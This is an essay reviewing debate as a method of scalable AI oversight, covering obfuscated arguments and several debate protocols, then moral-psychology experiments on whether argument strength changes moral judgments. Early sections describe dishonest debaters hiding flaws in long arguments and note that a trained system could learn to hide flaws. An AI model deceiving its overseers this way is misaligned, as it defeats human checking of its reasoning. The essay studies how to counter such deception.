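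If the steps aren't independent, the chance that they are all true could be anything from zero to 99.9%. It is 99.9% if the steps would all fail together, and zero if it is certain that exactly one of them is false, as with the bridge. A judge who considers the steps one at a time would give each a 99.9% chance of being true in all of these cases.

Spot checks do little to help a judge evaluate a long argument. If one of an argument's 1,000 steps is false, she would have to check 500 different steps to have an even chance of finding it. If she starts out thinking the argument is equally likely to be sound or to have one false step, she should be 50.03% confident that it is sound after checking one random step and finding no error, and 53% confident after checking 100 different steps and finding none.

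Occasional mistakes by the judge can hide even this weak signal. If she misjudges 1% of steps, she will reject a randomly chosen step 1.0% of the time when the argument is sound and 1.1% of the time when it has one flaw.

The judge needs a way to handle a debater who says, "There is a mistake somewhere, but I can't find it." If she ignores the objection unless the debater can point to the mistake, liars will win whenever they hide a flaw well enough, and a system trained under this rule will learn to hide flaws. But if she accepts the objection, a liar can use it to defeat any long argument for a true conclusion.

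The judge could try to estimate how likely it is that the opponent would have found a flaw if there were one. But the honest debater may be unable to help her. A physicist might sense that an argument takes an unnatural route because she has solved hundreds of similar problems, but she can't easily pass that experience on to a judge during a debate.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find one flaw, or robust enough that it fails only if it has many flaws. They think many important decisions can't be justified by arguments of either sort. In complexity theory terms, limiting the debaters to polynomial time reduces what debate can settle from PSPACE to the class MA, roughly the set of questions whose answers have a proof short enough for the judge to check with a small chance of error.

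### Writing the whole argument out

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols that don't require the honest debater to have unlimited computing power. The debaters must be able to spell out all of their reasoning in steps that a person could check. An honest opponent can then go through the steps, find a bad one and show it to the judge. In one example, a language model writes a legal contract, and a human rater would have to read only a small, fixed number of sentences, however long the contract is.

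"Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" proves that the honest side has a winning strategy that takes a polynomial amount of work, even against a liar with unlimited computing power, and that the number of human judgments needed doesn't grow with the length of the argument. The paper extends this to judges whose answers vary randomly, and the main theorem for that case has been formalised in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

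This solves the problem of the 1,000-step argument if Bob can check each step directly, because he can read all 1,000. It also deals with the claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X, because Alice would have to write out the evidence in small steps, which would take far too long.

Unfortunately, the same requirement can defeat someone who is telling the truth. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI system's reasoning may be short while the version people can judge is too long for the system to produce. Human experts have a similar problem. According to Barnes and Christiano, an expert can reasonably be 90% confident about many questions, but she could write an argument that justifies the same confidence to a layperson, in a reasonable time, for far fewer of them.

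### Estimating the error instead of finding it

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) went back to breaking down arguments round by round, but no longer asked Bob to find the error. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then chooses one of them, says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and splits that claim. At the end, a person judges the last claim. Alice gains or loses points according to how far off Bob was and whether she got the direction right. Bob can also lose points in each round if his new estimates contradict his previous one.

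Suppose Alice has hidden one false claim among ten and doesn't know which it is. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice chooses a claim and bets that 90% is too low, and a person then judges that claim. She gains 0.1 points nine times in ten and loses 0.9 points one time in ten, so on average she gains nothing. To do better, she would have to know more than Bob about which claim is false.

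An honest prover can struggle to defend a long argument. Suppose Alice has a true conclusion that depends on 1,000 true steps. Bob can rate each step 99.9% likely and still say that the conclusion is probably false, since these estimates are consistent with one step being wrong. Alice can show only that he rated some step 0.1 percentage points too low.

The protocol therefore works for true conclusions only if their arguments are *stable*, meaning that small errors in the supporting claims have only a small effect on the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each supporting claim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability ρ × ε of being wrong. For an argument that needs all of its 1,000 steps, ρ is 1,000, because each step can have only a 0.1% chance of being wrong while it is certain that one of them is wrong and the conclusion doesn't follow.

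Arguments that combine many pieces of evidence can be much more stable. Suppose someone claims that most studies of a drug found it effective, and two-thirds of them did. At least a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the supporting ones, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4.

If Alice can find only unstable arguments for a true conclusion, she loses. But the protocol doesn't need stability to stop false arguments, so the researchers describe it as erring on the side of safety.

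The guarantee also holds only on average over a set of questions, not for each one. It assumes that Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then finds a good response to it. The proof shows that such a response exists and takes only moderately more computing than Alice uses, but constructing it by the proof's method requires the correct answers, so nobody could use that method in practice. Training would have to find Bob's strategy in some other way. The computing Bob needs also grows very quickly with the number of claims per round. One factor in the formula is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten.

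An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem, because it defined stability incorrectly. The version dated July 2026 corrects this.

### Ruling out fragile arguments

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) designed a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Alice splits her claim into parts and says whether each part is true. Bob then calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in the parts. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a part at random, with probabilities that depend on how errors could overturn the conclusion, and they repeat the process with that part. In the last round, a person judges whether the remaining claim is true.

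Bob has to understand how the argument fits together, but he doesn't have to know which parts are false. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, Alice claims that most published papers support an assumption. If she says two-thirds do when fewer than half do, at least a quarter of the papers she counts don't support it, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing her by checking one at random. But if she says 50 out of 99 do, a single wrongly counted paper would change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new rules, he can object that her argument is too sensitive.

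The measure of sensitivity is the same quantity, ρ, used in the definition of stability. Over *d* rounds, Bob's chance of catching a false claim is at least 1/ρᵈ. The table lists this minimum for four arguments, and its last column shows how many independent debates Bob would need for a 95% chance of catching Alice at least once.

| Argument | Claims in the full argument | Chance of catching a lie in one debate | Debates needed |
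|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of 99 papers, one round | 99 | 1 in 4 | 11 |
| The same structure repeated for three rounds | 970,299 | 1 in 64 | 191 |
| 50 of 99 papers, one round | 99 | 1 in 50 | 149 |
| All of 1,000 steps must hold | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |

Debate saves an enormous amount of work on the second argument. On the last two, it would be quicker to check everything.

Li and colleagues proved that honesty is a *dominant strategy* for both debaters, meaning that each does best by being honest whatever the other does. This guarantee is stronger than that of prover-estimator debate and holds for each individual question, provided Alice has an argument within the sensitivity limit and the debate runs enough times.

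Li and colleagues also proved that their protocol is close to the best possible for each problem. Any protocol that treats human judgment as a black box, which debaters can consult but can't look inside, needs a number of human judgments that grows in proportion to the same power of ρ. So new debate rules won't let people check fragile arguments with few judgments unless the rules use additional information about how people judge. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could "read the code" of human judgment, though they think some weaker assumption might help.

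The main results on all three protocols are theorems, and none of the papers reports an experiment on people or models. The theorems assume the person's rulings are correct, apart from the random variation the 2023 paper allows for. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human errors as an unsolved problem. There is also little experimental evidence for the step-by-step narrowing that these protocols share. Judges in Elasky and colleagues' study reached nearly the same verdicts whether or not they saw the rebuttals.

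### How a truth advantage could shrink with length

Most of the truth advantages researchers have measured come from questions that people can settle in a step or two. A line of arithmetic solves the sourdough puzzle, a quotation can settle what happened in a story, and a single failed test can show that a program is faulty. On such questions, a listener or opponent who looks for a mistake has a good chance of finding it.

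Suppose the false side's argument has one flaw at an unknown step, and the listener or opponent can check five steps. If they find the flaw, the false side fails. If they don't, listeners accept the argument 80% of the time, the same rate at which they accept a sound argument.

| Steps in the argument | Chance of finding the flaw | True side succeeds | False side succeeds | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
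| 5 | 100% | 80% | 0% | 80 points |
| 10 | 50% | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| 100 | 5% | 80% | 76% | 4 points |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 80% | 79.6% | 0.4 points |

The listeners are equally careful in every row. An experiment would need about 1,700 listeners on each side to have a good chance of detecting the 4-point advantage, and far more to detect the smallest advantage.

The honest side could even be at a disadvantage. The model assumes both sides can present their arguments equally well, but a liar can choose whichever false argument is easiest to present. An honest expert may have to turn years of experience into a long series of explicit steps. A judge may also find the liar's argument easier to read and mistake that for a sign that it is true.

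The risk that neither side can refute a flawed argument depends more on how few errors would overturn the conclusion, and whether any participant can find them, than on the length of the question or the argument. The length of the question is a poor guide because we can ask for a number's prime factors in one line, yet finding them can be hard. The number of steps in the argument is also an imperfect guide, because a long argument from many independent studies can survive several mistakes.

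Researchers could measure this on questions with known answers, such as physics problems or mathematical claims that software has verified. They would let persuaders on the false side make their arguments as long and intricate as they liked, and ask independent experts to look for the flaws. They could then compare the truth advantage across arguments that differ in number of steps and in sensitivity. If the advantage fell sharply for long, fragile arguments, a good result on short puzzles would be little reason to trust the same procedure on disputed questions that people argue about at length.

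## Whether moral judgments respond to the strength of arguments

Researchers can measure a truth advantage only if they know which conclusions are true, and for most moral questions they don't. Moral psychologists have instead written a strong argument and a weak argument for the same moral conclusion and randomly assigned people to read one or the other. *Argument strength* means how good a reason an argument gives, not how well it persuades. If the strong argument changes more minds, people may be responding to the quality of the reasons, and researchers can test this without deciding whether the conclusion is true.

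Both groups see the same conclusion defended, so seeing a defence alone can't explain a difference between them. If the researchers also make some people in each group wait before answering, they can see whether extra time changes judgments by itself or only helps people tell good arguments from bad ones.

### Julie and Mark

The best-known experiment of this kind is by Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene (2012). They recruited 142 people through a Harvard study pool and gave them a story by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues. Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on holiday from university, decide to have sex. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, decide not to do it again, and keep it a secret, which makes them feel closer. The story removes the usual grounds for objecting, but most people condemn the siblings anyway. Haidt uses the term *moral dumbfounding*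 for holding on to a judgment without being able to support it.

Each participant then read a defence of what the siblings did. The strong argument is that disgust at incest probably evolved because, for most of human history, siblings who slept together might conceive a child, who would be less likely to survive. Julie and Mark ran no such risk, so a reader's disgust can't be enough to justify calling their behaviour wrong. The weak argument is that it makes sense for siblings to have sex because they love each other and sex is the ultimate expression of love, that more sex would mean more love in the world, and that there is nothing wrong with trying something once.

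Participants rated the siblings' behaviour either at once or after a required two-minute wait. The strength of the argument made no difference among those who answered at once, but among those who waited, the strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one. The interaction between argument strength and waiting explained about 4% of the variation in ratings that the two factors didn't explain separately. By a rough calculation, waiting widened the gap between the strong and weak arguments by about 0.8 standard deviations, with a p-value of about 0.02.

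If this result is right, two minutes of thought is a reflection procedure that makes people more responsive to good reasons. The result would also count against Haidt's view that moral reasoning mostly justifies judgments people have already made by intuition.

The two arguments are reasonably well matched. Each has about 115 words, so length can't explain a difference in judgments, and the flaws in the weak one are easy to name. For example, it assumes that nothing is wrong with trying something once, which would also excuse a single burglary. But the arguments don't reach quite the same conclusion. The weak one's conclusion is that the siblings did nothing wrong, whereas the strong one shows at most that disgust is a poor reason to condemn them. A reader could accept the strong argument and still condemn them for another reason, or move only to the middle of the scale.

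Readers seem to have other reasons. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, found that people tend not to believe the story's claim that the act was harmless. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019) found that many people's judgments of supposedly harmless taboo violations depended on how likely they thought harm was. Someone who expects the secret to damage the family can reject an argument about contraception without ignoring reasons.

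### The replications

*Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) reports two preregistered replications with Czech students. Herec, Sýkora and colleagues describe the first in detail in *Reflektování a usuzování v morálním rozhodování*. The 347 students, from Masaryk University in Brno, read translations of the same story and arguments on their phones after lectures and rated the siblings' behaviour from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

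| Time to think | Weak argument | Strong argument | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.37 | 2.52 | 0.15 |
| Two minutes | 2.23 | 2.37 | 0.14 |

The gap was the same with and without time to think, and too small to be statistically significant. If the original effect had held, time to think would have widened the gap by about 1.2 points. By my calculation, the replication's margin of error allows a widening of up to about 0.6 points, so its result is hard to reconcile with the original. The replication is less informative about the gap itself, which could plausibly be anything from slightly below zero to nearly half a point.

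In the second replication, with 717 students, the strong argument did persuade more than the weak one, but the effect was very small and again did not depend on having time to think. The replications therefore leave evidence of only a slight response to argument strength, and they don't support the more interesting claim that reflection increases it.

Herec and colleagues think the original effect most likely came from an unusual sample. The Czech students found incest less acceptable overall than the Harvard participants did, which may mean they were less liberal, and people with firm opinions are harder to persuade. They also suggest the Czech students may have worried about classmates seeing their answers.

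The scale may also have hidden some of the effect. Of the 347 students, 35% chose the lowest rating and another 30% the next lowest. Someone whose condemnation softens slightly may still choose the lowest rating. A less extreme story would make a small effect of strength easier to detect. But the clustering of ratings at the bottom of the scale can't easily explain why the Harvard participants responded to strength only after waiting.

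Extra time also does little when people have no argument to think about. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, people answering moral dilemmas under time pressure chose the option with the greatest overall benefit 48.6% of the time, compared with 45.3% for people who had to wait. The difference was not statistically significant. *The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs* reports a similarly small, non-significant difference among about 1,500 people.

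Paxton, Ungar and Greene tried to encourage reflection by giving participants the Cognitive Reflection Test before a set of moral dilemmas. Those who took the test first more often favoured the greater good. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two failed replications of the study and describes one, in which taking the test first did not have this effect.

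Asking people to think about reasons may do more than giving them time. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* tested this without supplying any argument. Kara-Yakoubian (2025) reports in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* that people who thought about the reasons for their choices gave more weight to moral norms but not to consequences. A waiting period could therefore change judgments because participants come up with their own reasons, which is another reason to compare strong and weak arguments after the same wait.

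### Strength or mere exposure

Paxton, Ungar and Greene's design has no group that reads the story without an argument, so we can't tell whether a strong argument persuades people or a weak one puts them off. The table shows invented average ratings for three situations, on the same 1–7 scale.

| Condition | Strong argument persuades | Weak argument repels | Any argument persuades |
|---|---|---|---|
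| No argument | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Weak argument | 2.4 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Strong argument | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.9 |

An experiment that compares only the strong and weak arguments finds a gap of 0.5 in each of the first two situations. In the second, however, the strong argument brings nobody closer to accepting the conclusion, and the gap appears only because the weak argument makes people less willing to accept it. Their reaction would be sensible if they assumed the weak argument was the best anyone could make, but the researcher wrote it to be bad. In the third, exposure to an argument moves people by half a point whatever its quality, and a researcher who compared the strong argument only with no argument would mistake this for responsiveness to reasons.

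Researchers also need strong and weak arguments for the opposite conclusion. If people show belief bias, accepting good arguments only for what they already believe, the strong argument will persuade them more than the weak one only on that side. In Brno, two-thirds of the ratings were already at 1 or 2, so arguments that the siblings did wrong could hardly move them further. This test therefore needs a question on which people are more evenly divided.

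Arguments matched for length can still differ in more than strength. The strong argument about incest sounds like a biology lecture, and the weak one recommends that siblings try it. The roughly 1,200 people in the three experiments all read the same two texts, so a better test would use many arguments on many questions. Language models could easily write them, with matched length and tone and a known flaw in each weak version. Hackenburg and colleagues worked on that scale with political issues, but they varied the models' strategy, not the quality of the reasons.

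### Reasons and changed decisions

In *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018) tested whether reasons reverse a decision someone has already made. Participants chose one of two options in a moral dilemma, then read reasons for their own choice, reasons for the other option, or both. People who read only opposing reasons changed their decision more often than people who read only supporting ones, but the effects were consistently small. Most participants kept their decision whichever reasons they read, and the initial decision predicted the final one much better than the reasons did.

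Participants also rated the reasons for their own choice more favourably than the reasons against it. Stanley and colleagues attribute this partly to motivated thinking, which is plausible, but people who chose an option because they found the reasons for it better would give the same ratings without any bias.

People who keep their decision after reading opposing reasons may still be responsive to reasons. Dilemmas are hard because there are reasons for both options, and someone who weighed the opposing reasons before choosing learns nothing by reading them again. The study would test responsiveness better if some people had read good opposing reasons and others bad ones.

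A changed decision isn't necessarily a response to reasons. People give different answers to the same dilemma on different occasions, and *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* found little sign that this is because they have thought of new reasons. People whose rating changed between the first and second rounds were more likely than others to change it again in the third, and those who said they had thought more about a scenario or discussed it accounted for only a few of the changes. Moral questions therefore need a control group that answers twice, just as factual ones do.

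Counterexamples may be more effective. Zachary Horne, Derek Powell and John Hummel (2015) gave people a dilemma in which almost everyone thinks it is wrong to do whatever produces the most benefit. In a standard example, a surgeon could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Their judgments contradicted a utilitarian principle that they otherwise strongly endorsed. After considering the dilemma, participants agreed with the principle less, and the change lasted for hours.

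This looks like a response to logic, since a universal principle is false if it fails in one case. But the contradiction doesn't settle which belief to give up. A committed utilitarian would keep the principle and decide that the surgeon should operate. So the experiment shows that people notice an inconsistency and respond to it, in this case by trusting their judgment of the example more than the principle.

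### Ethics classes

Moral arguments may need more time to work than the few minutes they get in an experiment, and ethics classes give them longer. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of eating meat or of charitable giving. Each group read a philosophy article, could watch a video, and had a 50-minute discussion. The researchers then looked at what the students bought with their campus dining cards.

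In an early summary of the results by Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2019), 43% of the meat group agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. That is a persuasion rate of about a fifth among students who wouldn't otherwise have agreed. Opinions on other ethical questions didn't differ between the groups. The share of purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. That analysis covered 5,981 purchases, and the published version used nearly 14,000 receipts, according to Scientific American.

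The purchases are valuable evidence because the students didn't know that anyone was studying what they bought. Students might tell a researcher what they think their teachers want to hear, but they had no reason to choose their lunch to please one. The charity group also rules out the possibility that just any philosophy class would have had this effect.

The study can't show that the strength of the arguments was responsible, because no group read a weak argument against eating meat or a good argument in favour of it. The video or the opinions of other students may have influenced behaviour, and *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* acknowledges that it is unclear which part of the teaching did. Schwitzgebel told Scientific American that the team chose the topic partly because students' attitudes to it are variable and unstable, so a similar class on abortion might have influenced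 fewer students.

A follow-up, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer's *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, comes closer to separating the effect of arguments from that of images. All 730 students read an argument for vegetarianism by the philosopher James Rachels and discussed it for 50 minutes, and half also watched an advocacy video with footage from factory farms. Comparing the two halves shows what the footage adds to the argument, but measuring the effect of the argument alone would also require students who received neither.

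Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, compared 137 students taking a semester-long introductory moral philosophy course at Princeton with 62 who were not. The course presented arguments on both sides of issues such as abortion, euthanasia and reparations for slavery. The philosophy students' ratings on a seven-point scale changed by about a quarter of a point more, on average, than the other students' did. The survey also included seatbelt laws and vaccine mandates, which the course didn't get to, and views on those didn't change. This suggests that the teaching on each topic mattered, not just taking a philosophy course.

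Students who came to rely less on intuition changed their views more. Relying more on deliberation was associated with greater confidence, but not with changed views. Oktar and colleagues conclude that arguments change moral views mainly by making people doubt their intuitions. The strong argument about Julie and Mark is meant to work this way. But the students chose whether to take the course, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure. Because the main measure counts movement in either direction, we also can't tell whether students moved toward the side with the better arguments.

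### Who decides which argument is strong

All of these designs need a way to tell strong arguments from weak ones that doesn't depend on how well they persuade. Much persuasion research lacks one. In the 1980s, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed an influential theory of when people think carefully about a message. They asked people in a pretest to think about each argument, and counted it as strong if their thoughts were mostly favourable. Daniel O'Keefe and Sally Jackson objected in the 1990s that this is circular, because an argument that people like in a pretest will persuade similar people in the main experiment.

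If one argument persuades 60% of people in a pretest and another persuades 40%, the main experiment should produce roughly the same figures whether people are weighing the reasons or just enjoying the prose. This was acceptable for Petty and Cacioppo's purposes because they wanted to know when people think carefully, and for that they needed only arguments whose effects depend on thought. But the method can't show whether people respond to good reasons, because it is circular to define "good" as "persuasive" and then test whether good arguments persuade.

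Researchers could instead ask moral philosophers, who are trained to evaluate arguments and can rate them without knowing how anyone else responded. But philosophers have opinions about the conclusions, and like Stanley and colleagues' participants, they may give higher ratings to arguments on their own side. They may also disagree about whether a type of argument is any good. Some would accept the argument that disgust at incest has lost its evolutionary purpose. Others would reply that if compassion evolved to help people cooperate with their neighbours, the same reasoning would discredit compassion for distant strangers. One safeguard is to count an argument as strong only if philosophers who reject its conclusion also rate it highly.

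An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, so validity doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the conclusion. But anyone can make a bad argument valid by adding a premise. "Siblings love each other, and whatever people who love each other do together is permissible, so Julie and Mark did nothing wrong" is valid but unconvincing, since the second premise is false. Most good moral arguments aren't valid, because they weigh considerations against each other. Validity therefore works best for comparing two versions of one argument.

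Trouche and colleagues changed the question in the Linda puzzle so that the same argument, word for word, became invalid. A moral version could give everyone the strong argument about the siblings Julie and Mark, but have half of them read a story in which the two used no contraception, which would make one of the argument's premises false. Since the new story also describes a riskier act, some people would have to read each story without any argument, so that researchers could subtract the effect of the story. If the argument persuaded people equally well in both versions, they would be responding to something other than its reasons.

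Researchers could also measure an argument's strength by having an opponent reply to it and seeing how much of its effect on listeners remains. Misleading arguments are less likely to score well on this measure than on a pretest, since a capable opponent can expose a hidden assumption or a misleading comparison. But it still measures persuasion, and the result depends on the opponent's skill and on whether listeners can tell a good reply from a bad one. It would also rate obfuscated arguments as strong, because nobody can find the mistake in them.

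## From questions with answers to questions of value

Suppose a procedure has done well on quiz questions, and researchers now use it to ask whether it is wrong to eat meat from factory farms. Equally skilled persuaders argue each side. When they argue that it is wrong, 30% of the listeners who disagree change their minds. When they argue that it is acceptable, only 10% of those who disagree do. The researchers conclude that eating this meat is probably wrong. They need four premises to get there:

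1. The procedure has a truth advantage on questions with known answers.
2. It has this advantage because listeners respond to good reasons, and not because they already know something about the answers.
3. Questions of value have reasons of the same kind.
4. The conditions of the quiz experiments carry over to the moral question. These include the persuaders' skill, the format, the length of the arguments and the listeners' confidence.

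Each of the four premises can be false even if the others are true. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be 41%.

### Where the advantage comes from

Some procedures do have a truth advantage. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 debate study, judges who started out wrong switched about three times as often as those who started out right, much as in the example. But models that were free to invent evidence moved people about equally for and against conspiracy theories. So a good result for debate is weak evidence about conversations with one persuader.

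There is less evidence that listeners' response to reasons produces the advantage. The Linda puzzle provides the best, because the same words persuaded many people when the argument was valid and almost nobody when it wasn't. In most of the larger experiments, listeners could also rely on verified quotations or facts they half remembered.

If listeners resist false answers mainly because they already know they are false, then on a moral question they will resist whatever conflicts with their existing convictions. The experiment on factory farming would then only measure the opinions listeners already held.

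### Reasons about facts and reasons about values

Many moral disagreements are partly about facts, and a procedure that works on factual questions should help with that part. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, point out that people's values are entangled with many facts about the world. Someone's view of factory farming may depend on whether chickens suffer in cages or whether people need meat to stay healthy.

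*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives a more fanciful example. Alfred wants his new puppy Doggo to be happy, but Doggo is a simple robot built by aliens, and it feels nothing. If Alfred knew this, he would stop caring whether Doggo is happy. A procedure with a truth advantage on factual questions could help him find out.

Other disagreements remain even when people agree on the facts. Two people might know exactly how much chickens suffer and still disagree about how much that suffering counts against the pleasure of eating them. Laughlin's first condition for a demonstrable answer is an agreed system of concepts, which these two people may not have.

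*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) shows how much the outcome of a debate can depend on the judge's standard. In its debates between language models about free will, a debater with a supernaturalist position did badly when the judge scored arguments purely on logic. When the judge scored them purely on ethics, the same general arguments won most of the debates, largely because the debater presented free will as a precondition for moral responsibility. We can say that the ethical judge used the wrong standard, because free will might not exist even if morality would be better off with it. It is much harder to say which standard is wrong when the question itself is about ethics.

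One reply is that people should use the standards of reasoning that have proved accurate in physics, mathematics and statistics. Carlsmith credits this proposal to a discussion with Nick Beckstead but isn't convinced by it. If simplicity is a good sign in science because the truth about nature is often simple, that gives us no reason to prefer simple moral theories unless moral truth is often simple too, and nobody has checked whether it is.

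Some standards can be justified without relying on their accuracy in science. In another of Carlsmith's examples, Francene prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. She pays to swap one holiday ticket for another until she has her original ticket and less money. She has a reason to fix these preferences whatever the truth about holidays, so listeners' ability to notice inconsistencies is probably useful on moral questions too. But consistency rules out very little. Carlsmith thinks someone could be perfectly coherent in wanting as much suffering as possible.

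### Debating questions that have no answer key

Even if moral reasons are similar to factual ones, the procedure may not work equally well on moral questions and quiz questions. On moral questions, listeners may be more confident, and the arguments may be longer and harder to check. Irving and Askell think debate could remove the biases of good judges and reinforce those of weak ones. The ability a judge needs may also vary by question, in which case the same person could be a good enough judge for a debate about physics but too weak for one about race.

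They therefore propose starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge doesn't, and working up to value-laden ones. Their informal trials suggest that small details of the format can matter. In one debate about theoretical computer science, a layperson misunderstood the question and believed the liar, and the honest debater never found out why. In the next debate, on a different question, they let the judges ask questions throughout, and all of them identified the honest debater. Two debates can't establish the cause, but such a misunderstanding would be harder to notice on a moral question, where there is no known answer to check the judge against.

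Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025, NeurIPS), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, had language models debate subjective questions. These have no answer key, so the researchers recorded what each of four models believed. They started with 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, plus some contentious ones such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They asked each model every question five times and took its most common answer. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145.

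The models then argued both for and against their own beliefs, in debates and in consultancies. The judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a less capable model instructed to be objective. All four models were more persuasive when arguing for what they believed, and the researchers take this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

A simpler explanation is that the judge and the debaters had similar beliefs. The judge chose the same answer in 78% of the consultancies on a given question and in about 85% of the debates, although different models were arguing. The researchers suspect that the judge's prior beliefs mattered a lot, but they didn't measure them. Suppose a judge ignores every argument and picks its favourite answer 85% of the time, and a debater shares the judge's view on 80% of questions. The debater will win 71% of the time when defending its own beliefs and 29%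 when arguing against them.

To test this, researchers could ask the judge for its answers beforehand and look at the questions where it disagreed with the debater. Dropping questions where a model wavered may also have removed many of the hardest dilemmas.

The researchers also had GPT-5 compare individual arguments without telling it what the debaters believed. It tended to prefer arguments that went against the debater's beliefs, rating them clearer and more relevant. So the more persuasive side wasn't the one with the better-rated arguments. On a quiz, we could use the answer key to check whether to trust persuasiveness or the ratings.

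### What a change of mind is worth

Suppose the rates in the factory-farming example come from a quiz, so that the procedure persuades 30% of dissenting listeners when the answer argued for is true and 10% when it is false. If a listener changes her mind, we should use Bayes' rule to multiply the odds that her new answer is right by 30/10, or 3. If we initially gave that answer a 50% chance of being right, the odds go from 1:1 to 3:1, a probability of 75%. If we gave it a 10% chance, the odds go from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of only 25%. So a good procedure can persuade someone of a surprising moral conclusion that is still probably false.

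We don't know that the ratio is 3 on a moral question. The table shows what happens if we think there is only an even chance that the quiz rates carry over. In the third column, if they don't, the procedure persuades 20% of dissenters whichever side is right. In the last column, if they don't, the rates reverse, and the procedure persuades 10% when arguing for the right answer and 30% when arguing for the wrong one.

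| Probability before the change of mind | Rates carry over | Carry over, or no advantage | Carry over, or reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 63% | 50% |
| 20% | 43% | 29% | 20% |
| 10% | 25% | 16% | 10% |

In the last column, the listener's change of mind is no evidence. A reversal is plausible, since arguments for the wrong answer are more persuasive than arguments for the right one whenever the wrong answer fits better with what listeners already believe.

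The ratio also depends on the persuaders' skill. In the earlier model of lone persuaders, where skill helps both sides equally, it falls from 1.31 with no extra skill to about 1.02 at the highest skill level. At that level, a change of mind caused by a lone persuader would raise a probability of 50% only to 50.4%.

We don't know the starting probability either. A quiz researcher can make it 50% by having half the persuaders argue for the true answer, but a moral question often has more than two possible answers. If we think five views about how much people should give to charity are equally plausible, each starts at 20%, and a ratio of 3 raises one of them to 43%. We can also easily count the same intuition twice. If we think a conclusion is likely because it feels right, and the listeners accept the case for it because it feels right to them too, their agreement should raise the probability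 by less than we calculated.

Asking more listeners doesn't solve the problem. If ten people changed their minds independently, we would multiply the odds by 3 for each person, or by about 59,000 in total. But they all heard similar arguments and probably grew up with similar moral views, so they could all make the same mistake.

With enough listeners, we could measure precisely which side persuades more. But we would still need to know how often the more persuasive side is the true one, and we can't work that out from average rates. Suppose the true side persuades 30% of listeners on average and the false side 10%. If those rates hold on every quiz question, the true side always persuades more. But the averages would be the same if the true side persuaded 40% of listeners and the false side none on three-quarters of the questions, and the reverse happened on the rest. The more persuasive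 side would then be true only 75% of the time, however many listeners we recruited. Researchers who want to use the test on moral questions should report this percentage as well as the average truth advantage.

### What the test would show on different views of morality

*Moral realists* think there are moral truths that don't depend on anyone's opinion. For them, it makes sense to test a procedure on questions with known answers, as one would test a measuring instrument. Carlsmith cites the philosopher David Enoch's comparison with telling the time, where the ideal judge is the person whose judgement tracks the actual time. If listeners reliably follow good reasons, a realist can treat the result on factory farming as evidence that eating the meat is wrong.

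Realists have trouble explaining why a skill that works on questions about canoes and sourdough would also pick up moral facts. *The despair of normative realism bot* describes a version of realism on which moral judgements are true only if there are facts over and above those about the natural world. Facts about ships and vaccines leave evidence that corrects people's mistakes, but it's hard to see how these further facts would. Realists can reply that numbers leave no such evidence either, and people argue about mathematics very successfully. This is a good reply, though mathematicians also agree on what counts as a proof. Realists who think that goodness is part of the natural world have an easier time. If goodness consists in wellbeing, for example, researchers can partly measure it.

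Others identify the right answer with the judgement a person would reach under ideal conditions, such as having all the relevant information. Carlsmith calls this *idealizing subjectivism*, the view that something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, she would have certain attitudes toward it after some process of idealisation. On this view, the process doesn't discover an answer that was already there, so the experiment can't show that the process tracks one. It might instead show which processes should count as ideal.

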